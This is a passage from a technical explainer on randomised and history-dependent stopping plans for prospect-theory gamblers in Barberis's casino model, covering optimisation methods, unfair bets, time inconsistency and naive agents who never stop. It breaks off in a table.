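Without probability weighting, the gambler's valuation is linear in the probabilities, so he follows the gain-exit plan and gains nothing by tossing a coin. He prefers this plan to a single bet because his utility is S-shaped. Both give him a 50% chance of winning $1, but the plan carries a 25% chance of losing $2 instead of a 50% chance of losing $1. He minds the plan's risk less because the second dollar of a gain or loss changes his utility by only 41% as much as the first. The plan's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.626, or 0.093.

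With linear utility and the weighting restored, the loss-exit plan becomes the best plan without a coin. A 25% chance of winning $2 is now worth much more, because the second dollar counts as much as the first. Using a coin so that the gambler enters only about 90% of the time improves the plan slightly. His chance of losing $1 falls from 50% to 45%, and his chance of winning $2 falls from 25% to 22.5%. The loss term shrinks by 0.020 and the gain term by 0.019, so the plan's value rises from 0.1293 to 0.1303.

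Removing only loss aversion makes the coin more useful. The loss-exit plan is then worth 0.025, and a coin almost doubles that to 0.049. With the coin, the gambler enters about 85% of the time and plays again after a win about 36% of the time. Loss aversion makes every losing outcome worse, so it reduces the value of entering the casino with or without a coin, but it doesn't cause him to randomise.

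The coin helps in all three versions with probability weighting and makes no difference in the version without it. Probability weighting favours the loss-exit plan, while the S-shape favours the gain-exit plan. In the full model these effects largely offset each other, and loss aversion then makes every plan without a coin worse than staying out. The S-shape also affects how the gambler uses the coin. When utility is linear, he always plays again after a win, but with the S-shape he does so only 45% of the time, because the second dollar adds little utility.

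### What memory can and cannot replace

In longer games, the betting history can sometimes do the work of a coin. To see why *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* can treat any history-based plan as a mixture of plans that ignore history, imagine many gamblers following the same history-based plan:

1. For each combination of round and winnings, count the gamblers who are still playing when they get there.
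2. Find the share of them who leave at that point.
3. Replace their rule with a coin that tells any gambler at that point to leave with a probability equal to this share.

The outcome of the next bet doesn't depend on earlier ones, so the same share of gamblers reaches each later point under both rules. The two rules therefore give the same chances of every final result and of leaving at any given time. The gambler could also toss all the coins before he starts, so the history-based plan amounts to a mixture of plans that use neither coins nor memory. If his valuation were quasi-convex, he would therefore gain nothing from remembering the order of his wins and losses.

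Hu's six-round example shows the gain that memory can bring. A gambler who is $1 ahead after five bets can leave with $1 or play the last bet and end with $2 or $0. Always leaving at this point and always playing on are almost exactly equally good, and either way the whole plan is worth 0.250440. Leaving half the time is better because it gives him some chance of ending with $1 and some chance of ending with $2.

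He can do that without a coin. Under his plan, he can be $1 ahead after five bets in only two ways, which are equally likely. He can win three bets and then lose two, or he can win two, lose one, win one and lose one. If he leaves after one sequence and plays on after the other, he leaves exactly half the time, and the value of the plan rises to 0.250693.

A coin raises the value further, to 0.250702. The extra gain comes when he is $3 ahead after five bets, where it is best to leave about 3% of the time. Three equally likely sequences lead to this point, so with memory alone he could leave never, a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. Leaving a third of the time would be worse than never leaving, so he needs a coin to gain anything here.

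Memory is even less useful in the two-round game. Before entering, the gambler has no betting history, so memory can't replace the coin toss that makes him enter with probability 0.47. After the first bet, only one history leads to each level of winnings, so remembering it adds no information. Coin tosses can always replace memory, so He and colleagues allow them in their longer game and don't need to consider plans that also use the betting history.

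### How much the coin adds

In Hu's six-round example, the gain in CPT value is only about 0.1%, and memory alone provides almost all of it. Hu and colleagues find that adding a coin to Barberis's five-round case also improves the result only slightly. Their best plan matches his except at two points, where his always continues and theirs stops with probabilities of 0.9% and 3.7%.

Percentage increases can be misleading here because many CPT values are close to zero. In Tse's example with a utility exponent of 0.95, a coin raises the CPT value from 0.005 to 0.023, an increase of more than 350%. Certainty equivalents are a better measure. The table gives them for bets of $1,000 instead of $1.

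| Game | Utility exponent, loss aversion, weighting exponent | Without coin or memory | With coin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, main example | 0.5, 1.15, 0.5 | $0.00 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Two rounds, no loss aversion | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | $0.64 | $2.43 | $1.79 |
| Two rounds, linear utility | 1, 1.15, 0.5 | $129.31 | $130.26 | $0.95 |
| Two rounds, near-linear utility | 0.95, 1.45, 0.5 | $3.78 | $18.62 | $14.84 |
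| Six rounds | 0.9, 2.25, 0.4 | $214.73 | $214.98 | $0.25 |

Even the largest gain is less than 1.5% of the stake on a single bet. It occurs where the gambler without a coin is almost indifferent between entering and staying out. In the linear and six-round examples, he likes one plan so much that the coin can change it only slightly. In the main example, he is also fairly close to entering, but a tiny gain in utility is worth very little money to him because his utility function is very steep near zero.

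Real casinos also offer worse than fair odds. A bet on red at a roulette wheel with a single zero wins 18 times in 37, so a $1,000 bet loses about $27 on average. At these odds, the gambler in the main example would stay out of the casino even with the best coin. The near-linear gambler would stay out without a coin, because his loss-exit plan is worth less to him than not playing, but with a coin he would enter, and the chance to play would be worth about $9 to him.

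Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, study unfavourable bets without a deadline and allow the gambler to toss coins. They find that he leaves after a smaller fall from his highest winnings than he would with fair bets, and that he doesn't gamble at all if the odds are bad enough. They also find that the highest value he can achieve is finite for many parameters that would make it infinite with fair bets, because high targets are much harder to reach. On the roulette wheel, the chance of winning $100 before losing $1 is about 1 in 4,200, compared with 1 in 101 for fair bets. For the gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, this lowers the value of aiming for $100 from 1.04 to −1.89.

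## Compute the best randomised stopping plan

A gambler who can commit to a plan at the start should choose the one with the highest CPT value. With two rounds, only five plans don't use a coin, so trial and error is enough to find the best way to use one, but longer games need a systematic method.

### Why working backwards fails

The usual method for a series of choices is backward induction. It starts with the last choice, finds the best action there, replaces the choice with that action's value, and moves back one step. This works under expected utility because the chance of reaching a choice multiplies the value of every action there by the same number, so it can't change which action is best.

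Probability weighting removes that guarantee. Gilbert and Spanjaard, in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, illustrate the problem with the Allais paradox, a pair of common choices that expected utility cannot explain. An agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, the agent chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Gilbert and Spanjaard use other theories of choice, but CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters produces the same conflict. The agent prefers the gamble when planning ahead, but the certain $3,000 when the time comes to choose. The table shows certainty equivalents.

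| When the agent values the options | Taking the $3,000 | Taking the 80% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On reaching the choice | $3,000 | $2,270 |
| At the start | $737 | $868 |

Backward induction uses the first row, so it gives a plan worth $737 although one worth $868 is available. Once the agent reaches the choice, giving up certainty for an 80% chance cuts the decision weight from 1 to 0.61. Evaluated from the start, the same switch lowers the chance from 25% to 20% and the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26. The best action at any point therefore depends on how likely the agent is to get there and on what can happen elsewhere in the game.

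Barberis avoided backward induction by checking every plan for his five-round casino. In a game of T rounds, the gambler can face T(T + 1)/2 combinations of round and winnings, and he either stays or leaves at each. So there are 2 to the power T(T + 1)/2 plans without coin flips or memory, which is 32,768 for five rounds and about 69 billion for eight. Randomised plans cannot all be checked this way, because a stopping probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

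### Choose the final lottery first

The CPT value of a plan depends only on the probabilities of the final winnings. The gambler can therefore look for the best lottery first and worry about when to stop afterwards:

1. Work out which lotteries over final winnings some plan can produce.
2. Find the one with the highest CPT value.
3. Construct a plan that produces it.

Hu and colleagues trace this idea to a 2012 paper by Xu and Zhou on continuously moving prices. The third step is a version of the Skorokhod embedding problem, the problem of finding a rule that stops a random process so that its final value has a given distribution. With fair $1 bets, no deadline, and coin tosses allowed in deciding when to stop, a solution exists for every lottery with whole-dollar outcomes and an average of zero.

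Suppose the gambler wants to lose $1 with probability 60%, win $1 with probability 30%, and win $3 with probability 10%. Here are two plans that produce this lottery:

- Before starting, he draws a pair of limits. With probability 60% he will leave at −$1 or +$1, and with probability 40% he will leave at −$1 or +$3.
- He leaves if he loses the first bet. If he wins it, he leaves with probability 40%. Otherwise he plays until he is at −$1 or +$2, and if he reaches +$2, he bets once more and leaves.

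A CPT gambler values the two plans equally, although he would behave quite differently under them.

Coins also make the set of attainable lotteries convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. If one plan produces lottery A and another produces lottery B, the gambler can get any mixture of A and B by tossing a suitable coin at the door. Without a coin, a two-round game offers just five separate lotteries. With one, it offers every lottery that satisfies

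x₁ + x₂ = y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1/2

where x₁ and x₂ are the chances of winning at least $1 and $2, and y₁ and y₂ are the corresponding chances of losing. The two sums must be equal because the bets are fair. They can't exceed 1/2 because there are only two rounds. The first bet takes the gambler $1 away from zero, and a second bet from there is as likely to bring him back as to take him further, so his average distance from zero never exceeds $1. An even chance of winning or losing $2 is a fair lottery, but no two-round plan can produce it.

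These conditions describe a solid shape with the five deterministic plans at its corners. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it always has a maximum at a corner, and an expected-utility maximiser only needs to compare those five plans. CPT value can be highest at a randomised plan away from the corners, as it is in the main two-round example.

### Allow for the deadline

Hu and colleagues extend the method to any number of rounds. Their variables are the chances x₁ to x_T of winning at least each amount and the chances y₁ to y_T of losing at least each amount, so a five-round game has ten variables. They maximise CPT value subject to four conditions:

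- The chance of winning at least a given amount cannot rise with the amount, and the same goes for losses.
- x₁ + y₁ is at most 1.
- The x's and the y's have the same sum, because the bets are fair.
- The gambler can finish within T rounds.

The last condition is the hard one. To express it, they use the average distance between the final winnings and each level k. A bet changes this average only if the gambler is exactly at k when he places it. His distance from k then rises from 0 to 1, whereas a bet placed anywhere else is as likely to bring him closer as to take him further away. The final lottery therefore fixes the average number of bets he must place at each level. For a level k of zero or more, this number is

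2(xₖ₊₁ + xₖ₊₂ + … + x_T)

and the formula for losses has the same form.

The gambler must then fit these bets in before the deadline. His best schedule is to place them as early as possible, betting at each level until he has used up the average number of bets that the lottery requires there. Hu and colleagues prove that if this schedule misses the deadline, every other plan does too.

The schedule also gives the plan. Each level of winnings has a boundary round. If the gambler is at that level before its boundary round, he bets, and if he is there afterwards, he leaves. In the boundary round itself he may toss a coin, and he leaves with probability

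1 − (bets still required at this level) / (chance of being at this level in this round)

He therefore never needs to toss a coin in more than one round at the same level of winnings. Mathematicians call this a Root stopping rule, after David Root's 1969 work on continuous processes.

### The five-round solution

Barberis's five-round example has a utility exponent of 0.95, loss aversion of 1.5 and a weighting exponent of 0.5. In the best lottery that Hu and colleagues find, the gambler has a 50% chance of losing $1 and never loses more. The table shows the rest of the lottery.

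| Level of winnings | Chance of finishing there or higher | Average number of bets placed there |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.00% | 1 |
| $1 | 18.75% | 0.6250 |
| $2 | 12.73% | 0.3704 |
| $3 | 12.27% | 0.1250 |
| $4 | 3.15% | 0.0620 |
| $5 | 3.10% | 0 |

The gambler places exactly one bet at $0, so he always makes the first bet, and leaves if he ever returns to $0. He can be $2 ahead after two bets, with probability 0.25, or after four, with probability 0.125. The lottery requires an average of 0.3704 bets at $2. If he always bets when he is $2 ahead after two bets, that contributes 0.25 to the average and leaves 0.1204 for when he is $2 ahead after four. He should therefore leave in the second case with probability 1 − 0.1204/0.125, the 3.7% mentioned earlier. The same calculation gives the 0.9% chance of leaving when he is $4 ahead after four bets.

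The plan has a CPT value of 0.33696, compared with 0.33694 for the best plan without coins or memory. With $1,000 bets, the game would be worth about $318 to the gambler, two cents of which would come from the coins.

For this gambler, the method is far more useful for its speed than for its coins. Hu and colleagues timed both approaches on the same desktop computer:

| Rounds | Deterministic plans | Time to check them all | Time to solve the program |
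|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 39 seconds | 205 seconds |
| 6 | 2.1 million | 13 minutes | 220 seconds |
| 7 | 268 million | 27 hours | 280 seconds |
| 8 | 69 billion | 300 days (estimated) | 350 seconds |
| 20 | More than 10⁶³ | | 29 minutes |
| 50 | More than 10³⁸³ | | 7 hours |

Checking every plan is faster for five rounds, but it quickly becomes hopeless.

The program also improves on the six-round plan discussed earlier, which was found by trial and error. That plan tossed coins only after the fifth bet and had a value of 0.250702. The program's plan has a value of 0.257483, mainly because it adds a coin toss before the first bet that keeps the gambler out 20% of the time. With $1,000 bets, the best coin tosses are therefore worth about $6.70 to the gambler, not $0.25.

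A faster method may not find the best lottery. The attainable set is convex, but CPT value can have several local maxima over it because the weighting functions are concave for some probabilities and convex for others. The solver Hu and colleagues use improves an initial guess step by step, so it could stop at a local maximum that is not the highest.

They also suggest a shortcut for gamblers who can't or won't use a coin. The gambler solves the problem as if coins were allowed, then rounds each stopping probability to 0 or 1. This recovers Barberis's plan in the five-round game, but it doesn't always find the best plan. In the two-round game without loss aversion, rounding the 85% chance of entering to 1 and the 36% chance of playing again to 0 leaves a single bet, which is worth less than the loss-exit plan.

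### Where the coin tosses fall in longer games

In the five-round solution, both coin tosses come just before the deadline, when the gambler is well ahead. Hu and colleagues explain why by adding one round to a game. Suppose the gambler has won every bet so far. At the start, this was very unlikely, so all the relevant chances lie where his weighting function for gains is concave. If he plays the extra round some of the time, he keeps most of his chance of the current amount and adds a small chance of a larger one. So he does best to toss a coin, provided each further dollar adds less utility than the last.

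After losing every bet, he should leave, because by the curvature rule, mixing makes him worse off when losses are unlikely. Both results hold in long enough games, and two rounds are enough with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters.

The parameters still decide whether the best plan contains any coin tosses. In ten-round games with loss aversion of 1.5, Hu and colleagues find four different patterns:

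| Utility exponent | Weighting exponent | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | Leave when behind, and play on or toss a coin when ahead |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same, but with more chances to leave when ahead |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Leave when ahead and play on when behind, with no coin |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Stay out |

In the third row, the S-shaped utility makes the gambler willing to risk larger losses, and his probability weighting is too close to linear for tossing a coin to help.

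Tossing coins may also do little to reduce the number of rounds a gambler needs before he will enter. For a utility exponent of 0.88, loss aversion of 2.25 and a weighting exponent of 0.65 for both gains and losses, Barberis gave a plan without coins that makes a 26-round game worth entering. Hu and colleagues find that a gambler who can toss coins needs 25 rounds. If he distorts chances of losing more than chances of winning, with exponents of 0.61 and 0.69, he needs 39.

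As the number of rounds grows, the best value approaches the value of the game without a deadline, as long as that value is finite and some plan with limited losses achieves it. In a long game, the gambler then gives up little value by following the plan for the unlimited game and leaving when time runs out, though this is usually not the best plan.

### Unfair bets

The method relies on the bets being fair, since this is what forces the average of the final lottery to be zero. Hu and Zhou restore fairness by measuring winnings on a different scale. If the gambler wins each $1 bet with probability p, which is below 1/2, let

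ρ = (1 − p)/p

and replace winnings of k dollars by ρᵏ − 1. When p is 0.49, ρ is about 1.041. On the new scale, winning the first bet adds 0.0408 and losing it subtracts 0.0392. Multiplying these by their probabilities gives 0.02 in both cases, so the average change is zero. The same is true of a bet at any other level of winnings.

The best lottery must now average zero on the new scale. The scale stretches large gains because unfair odds make high targets harder to reach.

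To find the best lottery, Hu and Zhou first take the overall chances of finishing ahead and behind as given. They work out how best to spread the first across the possible gains and the second across the possible losses, and then choose the two overall chances together.

The plan that produces the lottery depends on the highest winnings the gambler has reached so far. He plays on after a small fall from this peak, stops after a large one, and may toss a coin to decide after a fall in between. Each new peak resets the limits for these falls. In the main example, the utility exponents are 0.6 for gains and 0.8 for losses, loss aversion is 1.05, and the weighting function raises each probability to the power 0.7. The table compares parts of the best plans for fair and unfair bets.

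| Highest winnings so far | Fair bets | 49% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Leave at once with probability 27%, otherwise at −$1 | Leave at once with probability 58%, otherwise at −$1 |
| $2 | Leave at $1 | Leave at $1 |
| $3 | Leave at $1 | Leave at $2 with probability 88%, otherwise at $1 |
| $5 | Still playing at $3 | Leave at $4 with probability 37%, otherwise at $3 |

With the unfair bets, the gambler plays for 5.3 rounds on average. The one-point change in the odds cuts the value of the game from 0.063 to 0.006. If his chance of winning each bet is only one third, he doesn't play.

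A gambler's weighting functions determine whether sufficiently bad odds always keep him out. If he distorts chances of winning no more than chances of losing, he stays out whenever his loss aversion is above a threshold set by the odds. Hu and Zhou prove that if he distorts chances of winning more than chances of losing, he always wants to enter with some probability, for the same reason as in the earlier one-bet example.

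They nevertheless write that a gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters stays out if his chance of winning each bet is below 0.3563. This conflicts with their theorem, since those parameters distort chances of winning more than chances of losing. The conflict matters little in practice, because with a one-in-three chance of winning a single bet, this gambler would gain from playing only if he played less than about once in three million opportunities.

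### Randomised limits for moving prices

Many stopping problems, such as when to sell a share, involve a price that moves continuously. Henderson and colleagues prove that if the value of a plan depends only on the distribution of the final price, the investor need only consider plans that draw a pair of price limits at random before starting and sell when the price reaches either one. If the valuation is also quasi-convex and satisfies a mild continuity condition, a single fixed pair of limits is enough.

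The proof shows how to draw the limits. For a price that is as likely to rise as to fall, suppose the target lottery gives outcome a below the starting price with probability P(a), and outcome b above it with probability P(b). The investor picks the pair a and b with a probability proportional to

P(a) × P(b) × (b − a)

Wider pairs need extra weight because the price is less likely to reach a distant limit. In the earlier casino example, the pair −$1 and +$1 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.36, and the pair −$1 and +$3 gets 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.24. These weights are in the ratio 60 to 40, as in the first of the two plans.

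Suppose an investor holds a share worth $100 whose price has no tendency to rise or fall. The investor counts every final price as a gain, has square-root utility, and weights a probability p of getting at least a given amount as p^0.75. Both functions are concave, so a result by Xu and Zhou, which Henderson and colleagues restate, gives the best lottery directly. The slope of the utility function at each outcome, multiplied by the slope of the weighting function at the chance of doing better, must be the same for all outcomes. The final price is therefore never below $50 and exceeds any higher amount x with probability (50/x)².

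Selling immediately is worth $100 to this investor. The best fixed pair of limits, selling at about $79 or $315, is worth about $106.74. The best lottery is worth $112.50, and the investor can produce it by randomly drawing a lower limit between $50 and $100 and an upper limit above $100.

The investor could also get this lottery without a coin, by remembering the share's peak price and selling the first time the price falls to half of it. When prices move continuously, memory can therefore fully replace the coin, but with $1 bets it often can't.

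Since different plans can produce the same lottery, an investor's behaviour may not reveal the valuation behind it. Henderson and colleagues point out that selling at a price the share has already passed through is inconsistent with the standard model, in which the investor uses fixed limits. But investors who use randomised limits also sell only at new highs or lows, so this pattern doesn't show that an investor maximises expected utility. The theorem also excludes investors who discount later payoffs, since they care about when they sell as well as the price.

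### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a more general model of repeated choice. At each step the agent is in one of several states and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* studies processes in which the payoff depends on the final state. It proves that the agent never needs to remember how it got to the current state, but may need to randomise.

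The example for the second claim uses the earlier choice between a safe payoff of 2 and a risky one that gives 5 with probability 10% and otherwise 1. From the initial state, the agent reaches this decision with probability 50%, ends with nothing with probability 10%, and returns to the initial state with probability 40%. Because the agent can return repeatedly, it eventually reaches the decision with probability 5/6.

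| Chance of taking the safe payoff | Chance of 5 | Chance of at least 2 | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 1.169 |
| 70% | 2.5% | 60.8% | 1.248 |
| 100% | 0% | 83.3% | 1.173 |

With the median parameters, the exact peak is nearer 64% than the 70% the paper reports, but the value barely changes between 60% and 75%. Randomising raises the certainty equivalent from about 1.20 to 1.29. The gain is this large partly because the two actions are almost equally good.

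The algorithm for larger processes also begins with the attainable lotteries, which are the combinations of probabilities with which the agent can reach the different payoffs. It divides this set into small cubes and checks the CPT value of one point in each. The result is guaranteed to be within a chosen margin of the best value, whereas a solver that gradually improves an initial guess can stop at a local optimum much further below it. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the process but exponentially with the number of different payoffs, so the method suits a large process with few possible payoffs better than a long casino game, where each extra round adds two more possible results.

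The guarantee also requires weighting functions with a limited slope. Tversky and Kahneman's functions are infinitely steep at probabilities of 0 and 1, so they don't meet this condition. A tiny error in a probability near 0 can cause a much larger error in the value, and the best randomised plans often use such probabilities.

### When coins make the problem easier

Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that allowing more plans can make the search for the best one easier. They study skew-symmetric bilinear utility, a theory that compares options in pairs and allows circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The best plan is the one whose worst defeat by any other plan is smallest.

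They illustrate circular preferences with three dice:

| Die | Faces | Chance of beating the next die |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25/36 against B |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 21/36 against C |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 21/36 against A |

Someone who prefers the die that is more likely to win has no best die, because each one loses to another. Randomising is strictly better under this criterion too, because a player who picks A with probability 3/13, B with 3/13 and C with 7/13 has an even chance against every die.

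A decision tree sets out every choice and chance event in order. Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that finding the best deterministic plan for such a tree is NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. Their proof starts from a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and builds a tree in which each deterministic plan corresponds to one way of setting the variables. The best plan then shows whether any setting satisfies all the conditions.

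With randomised plans, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because it becomes a linear program. The agent can take each branch with any probability instead of having to choose one. The probabilities of reaching different parts of the tree then satisfy linear equations, and the worst defeat can also be written with linear constraints.

Randomising makes the problem easier here because the criterion is linear in each of the two lotteries it compares. CPT value is not linear in the lottery, so the proof doesn't carry over to it. Randomising still replaces a huge number of separate plans with one convex set of lotteries, but CPT value can have many local maxima over that set, and no known method finds the highest one quickly in every case.

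## Ask whether the agent will keep to the plan

A gambler gets the full CPT value of a stopping plan only by following it to the end. Probability weighting makes this hard, because a plan that looks best when the gambler arrives can look wrong after a single bet.

### How one win changes the best choice

A gambler in the two-round casino has a utility exponent of 0.95, loss aversion of 1.45 and a weighting exponent of 0.5. Without a coin, his best plan is to leave after a loss and play again after a win (the loss-exit plan). But if he wins the first bet, he then prefers to leave. Leaving with $1 is worth 1 to him, while playing for an even chance of $2 or nothing is worth 0.68.

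His utility function and the second bet are the same as before, but he weights different probabilities. The table shows how playing again after a win changes the CPT value, judged at each time.

| When he judges it | Effect of a lower chance of at least $1 | Effect of a higher chance of $2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | −0.086 (from 50% to 25%) | +0.250 (from 0% to 25%) | +0.164 |
| After winning | −0.646 (from 100% to 50%) | +0.329 (from 0% to 50%) | −0.317 |

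The reason is the same as in the choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. His weighting function makes him very reluctant to give up a certain gain, and the $1 is certain only after he has won.

After a loss, he changes his mind the other way and plays again, because leaving is worth −1.45 and playing is worth −0.99. On arrival, he had judged that playing on after a loss would make his plan worse. He ends up following the gain-exit plan, the opposite of the loss-exit plan he chose. Judged on arrival, the gain-exit plan is worth −0.40. With $1,000 bets, that is as bad as losing about $256 for certain, while the loss-exit plan was as good as gaining almost $4.

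If the agent weights probabilities linearly, the chance of reaching a choice doesn't affect which action is best there. So an S-shaped utility function alone can't make the agent abandon the plan, as long as the reference point stays the same.

### Three kinds of agent

Economists call this change of mind time inconsistency. They distinguish three ways of dealing with it, a classification that Hu and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Strotz:

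- A precommitting agent makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it.
- A naive agent starts with the same plan but makes a new one before every bet, without foreseeing that he will.
- A sophisticated agent foresees his changes of mind but can't prevent them. He works backwards from the last bet, and at each point chooses what is best given what he will actually do later.

The table shows the CPT value, judged on arrival at the two-round casino, of what each agent actually does when they have a coin. The weighting exponent is 0.5 throughout.

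| Utility exponent, loss aversion | Precommitting | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.15 | 0.005 | −0.077 | 0 |
| 0.95, 1.45 | 0.023 | −0.332 | 0 |
| 0.3, 1.05 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With the parameters in the first two rows, the best plan is a loss-exit plan with some coin tosses added. Tse finds that the naive gambler tosses the coin at the door as planned, but once inside he always leaves after a win and plays again after a loss. The sophisticated gambler knows he would do the same, so he stays out.

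In the last row, the best plan is a gain-exit plan, and all three agents enter. Only the precommitting agent ever plays again after a win, because the other two prefer to leave. The coin therefore adds no value for those two, although it almost quadruples the plan's value for the precommitting agent.

A coin can still help a sophisticated gambler decide whether to enter. If his utility exponent is 0.3 and his loss aversion is 1.1, a coin would lead him to enter about 0.3% of the time instead of never, but the gain would be negligible.

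Longer games give similar results. Hu and colleagues calculate that a sophisticated gambler enters only one of four ten-round games, the one with a weighting exponent of 0.95. At that exponent his weighting is almost linear, and all three agents behave nearly alike. Hu and colleagues also prove that a sophisticated gambler never stays longer than a naive one. The naive gambler compares stopping with every possible plan, while the sophisticated gambler compares it only with plans he would carry out. So if stopping is best for the naive gambler, it is also best for the sophisticated one.

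### Obeying the coin

With a randomised plan, the gambler must also commit to accepting the result of the coin toss, because he may want to toss again, as in Zollman's example of Buchak's theory. With a utility exponent of 0.95, the best plan is worth 0.023 before he tosses the coin at the door. After the toss, it is worth 0 if the result is to stay out and 0.005 if the result is to enter, so he would rather toss again either way.

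If he tosses again whenever the coin tells him to stay out, he is certain to enter eventually and loses the benefit of randomising. If he tosses again after either result, he never decides. Hu and colleagues point out that a phone app can simulate a coin with any bias, but he can just as easily use the app to toss again.

The models avoid this problem by assumption. A precommitting agent obeys every toss in the plan. Tse assumes that a naive agent obeys the toss he makes now but can drop any toss he planned for later. Every result about naive agents who randomise depends on this limited commitment.

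Machina's reply to the charge of inconsistency gives another way for an agent to keep to his plan. A gambler who still takes past risks into account has no reason to toss again or change his plan, so he behaves like a precommitting agent without outside help. The naive agent values each new situation as if he had just arrived in it, but keeps his original reference point.

### Why a naive agent may never stop

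A deadline eventually forces a naive gambler to leave the casino. Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* (2015) that without a deadline, and when wealth moves continuously, a naive CPT agent who can't randomise never stops gambling.

Their proof starts with a single bet. Suppose a gambler counts gains dollar for dollar, counts losses 2.25 times as much, and has a weighting exponent of 0.65. He can take a bet that wins $19 with probability 5% and loses $1 with probability 95%. With linear weighting, the bet would be worth −1.19 and he would refuse it. But he weights the 5% chance as if it were 12.2% and the 95% chance as if it were 82.4%, so the bet is worth

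0.122 × 19 − 2.25 × 0.824 ≈ 0.46

and he accepts. He would refuse a less skewed bet that wins $9 with probability 10% and loses $1 otherwise.

Ebert and Strack show that an attractive bet of this kind exists at every level of wealth if the bet can be small enough. Over a very small range, the utility function is almost straight on each side of current wealth, so its curvature hardly matters. A kink still matters, because utility may be steeper just below current wealth than just above it. Let λ be the largest ratio between the two slopes at any level of wealth. A small fair bet with probability p of winning is attractive if

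w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)

w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

Together, these conditions require probability weighting to be strong enough to overcome loss aversion. Some p satisfies both if w⁺ has a slope above λ at 0 and w⁻ has a slope above λ at 1. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions are infinitely steep at those points, so such a p exists for any finite λ. With the parameters in the example, any chance of winning below 7.2% satisfies both conditions.

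Tversky and Kahneman's utility function is infinitely steep at the reference point, so it has no finite λ, but Ebert and Strack obtain similar results for it. They also show that the bet can be slightly unfair and still attract the gambler. With the median parameters, a $1 bet on a single roulette number, which pays $35 with probability 1/37, is worth about 13 cents to the gambler, even though it loses 2.7 cents on average.

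When wealth moves continuously, the gambler can create a skewed bet by choosing when to stop. If the game is fair and he plans to leave when he is down $1 or up $19, he has a 5% chance of reaching $19 first. The naive gambler follows this plan until he reaches one of the limits, and then thinks again:

- If he is down $1, stopping is worth −2.25. A new plan to stop at a loss of $1.05 or 5 cents is worth −1.97.
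- If he is up $19, stopping is worth 19. A new plan to stop at a gain of $18 or $38 is worth 20.4.

In both cases he continues. Since some plan always beats stopping, he never stops. If the odds are against him, he plays until he is bankrupt.

Expected-utility maximisers don't behave this way, even when they love risk. Ebert and Strack show that if utility grows no faster than exponentially, such a person will stop any game with a sufficiently unfavourable trend and small enough fluctuations. The never-stopping result therefore depends on probability weighting.

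The result also implies that a naive CPT investor would never sell a share, so the theory could not explain the disposition effect. He would never exercise an option to invest, even when investing at once would earn a profit and waiting for ever would earn nothing. Ebert and Strack regard these predictions as unrealistic. They note that the result needs a small, skewed bet to be available at all times, and one may not be available in blackjack at $10,000 a hand.

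### What a coin changes for the naive agent

An agent who can't randomise must either stop now or continue, so he keeps playing whenever some plan beats stopping. If he can toss a coin, the best plan may include some chance of stopping now. Henderson and colleagues use this to argue that a naive agent may stop after all.

The gambler can play the bet that wins $19 or loses $1, or stop at once. Always playing is worth 0.46 to him, but playing with a probability of about three quarters is worth 0.67, so he prefers to stop at once about a quarter of the time.

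Tse gives a general condition for this. If the gambler plays a fair bet slightly less often than always, he reduces his chances of both winning and losing. A fair bet's possible gain and possible loss are equal once each is multiplied by its probability, so with linear utility on each side of the reference point the change in value is proportional to

λw⁻′(1 − p) − w⁺′(p)

Here λ is his loss aversion, and w⁻′ and w⁺′ are the slopes of the weighting functions. Since λ is above 1, playing less often helps if

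w⁻′(1 − p) > w⁺′(p)

This condition is also enough for S-shaped utility if p is below 1/2 and every loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The condition usually holds because typical weighting functions are steeper near 1 than near 0. The table shows which chances of winning below 50% satisfy Ebert and Strack's conditions and which satisfy Tse's.

| Weighting function | A small bet beats stopping, loss aversion 2.25 | The same, loss aversion 1.5 | Sometimes stopping beats always betting |
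|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, exponent 0.65 | Below 7.2% | Below 17.6% | Below 50% |
| Goldstein and Einhorn | Below 3.5% | Below 10.4% | Below 50% |
| Prelec | Below 6.2% | Below 13.9% | 0.18% to 50% |

With Tversky and Kahneman's exponents of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and loss aversion of 2.25, all the conditions hold when the chance of winning is between 0.23% and 8.39%.

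This comparison shows that one particular bet is worse than a mixture of that bet and stopping. It does not yet prove that a naive agent stops, because some other plan may be better than the mixture. If the best plan gives no chance of ending at the agent's current wealth, he will continue, as Ebert and Strack predict. In the example, he would do even better by aiming for much more than $19, and because he counts gains dollar for dollar, some higher target is always better.

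### The best lottery can include staying put

Tse therefore looks for cases where a best lottery exists and includes the starting level of wealth. In one example, the gambler's utility rises dollar for dollar with gains up to a cap, then stays flat. The cap could represent the point at which a casino asks him to leave. Losses have no cap and count λ times as much as gains.

Suppose the cap is $100, λ is 2.25 and the weighting exponent is 0.65. Tse's formula gives this lottery:

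| Final winnings | Probability |
|---|---|
| +$100 | 2.9% |
| $0 | 20.6% |
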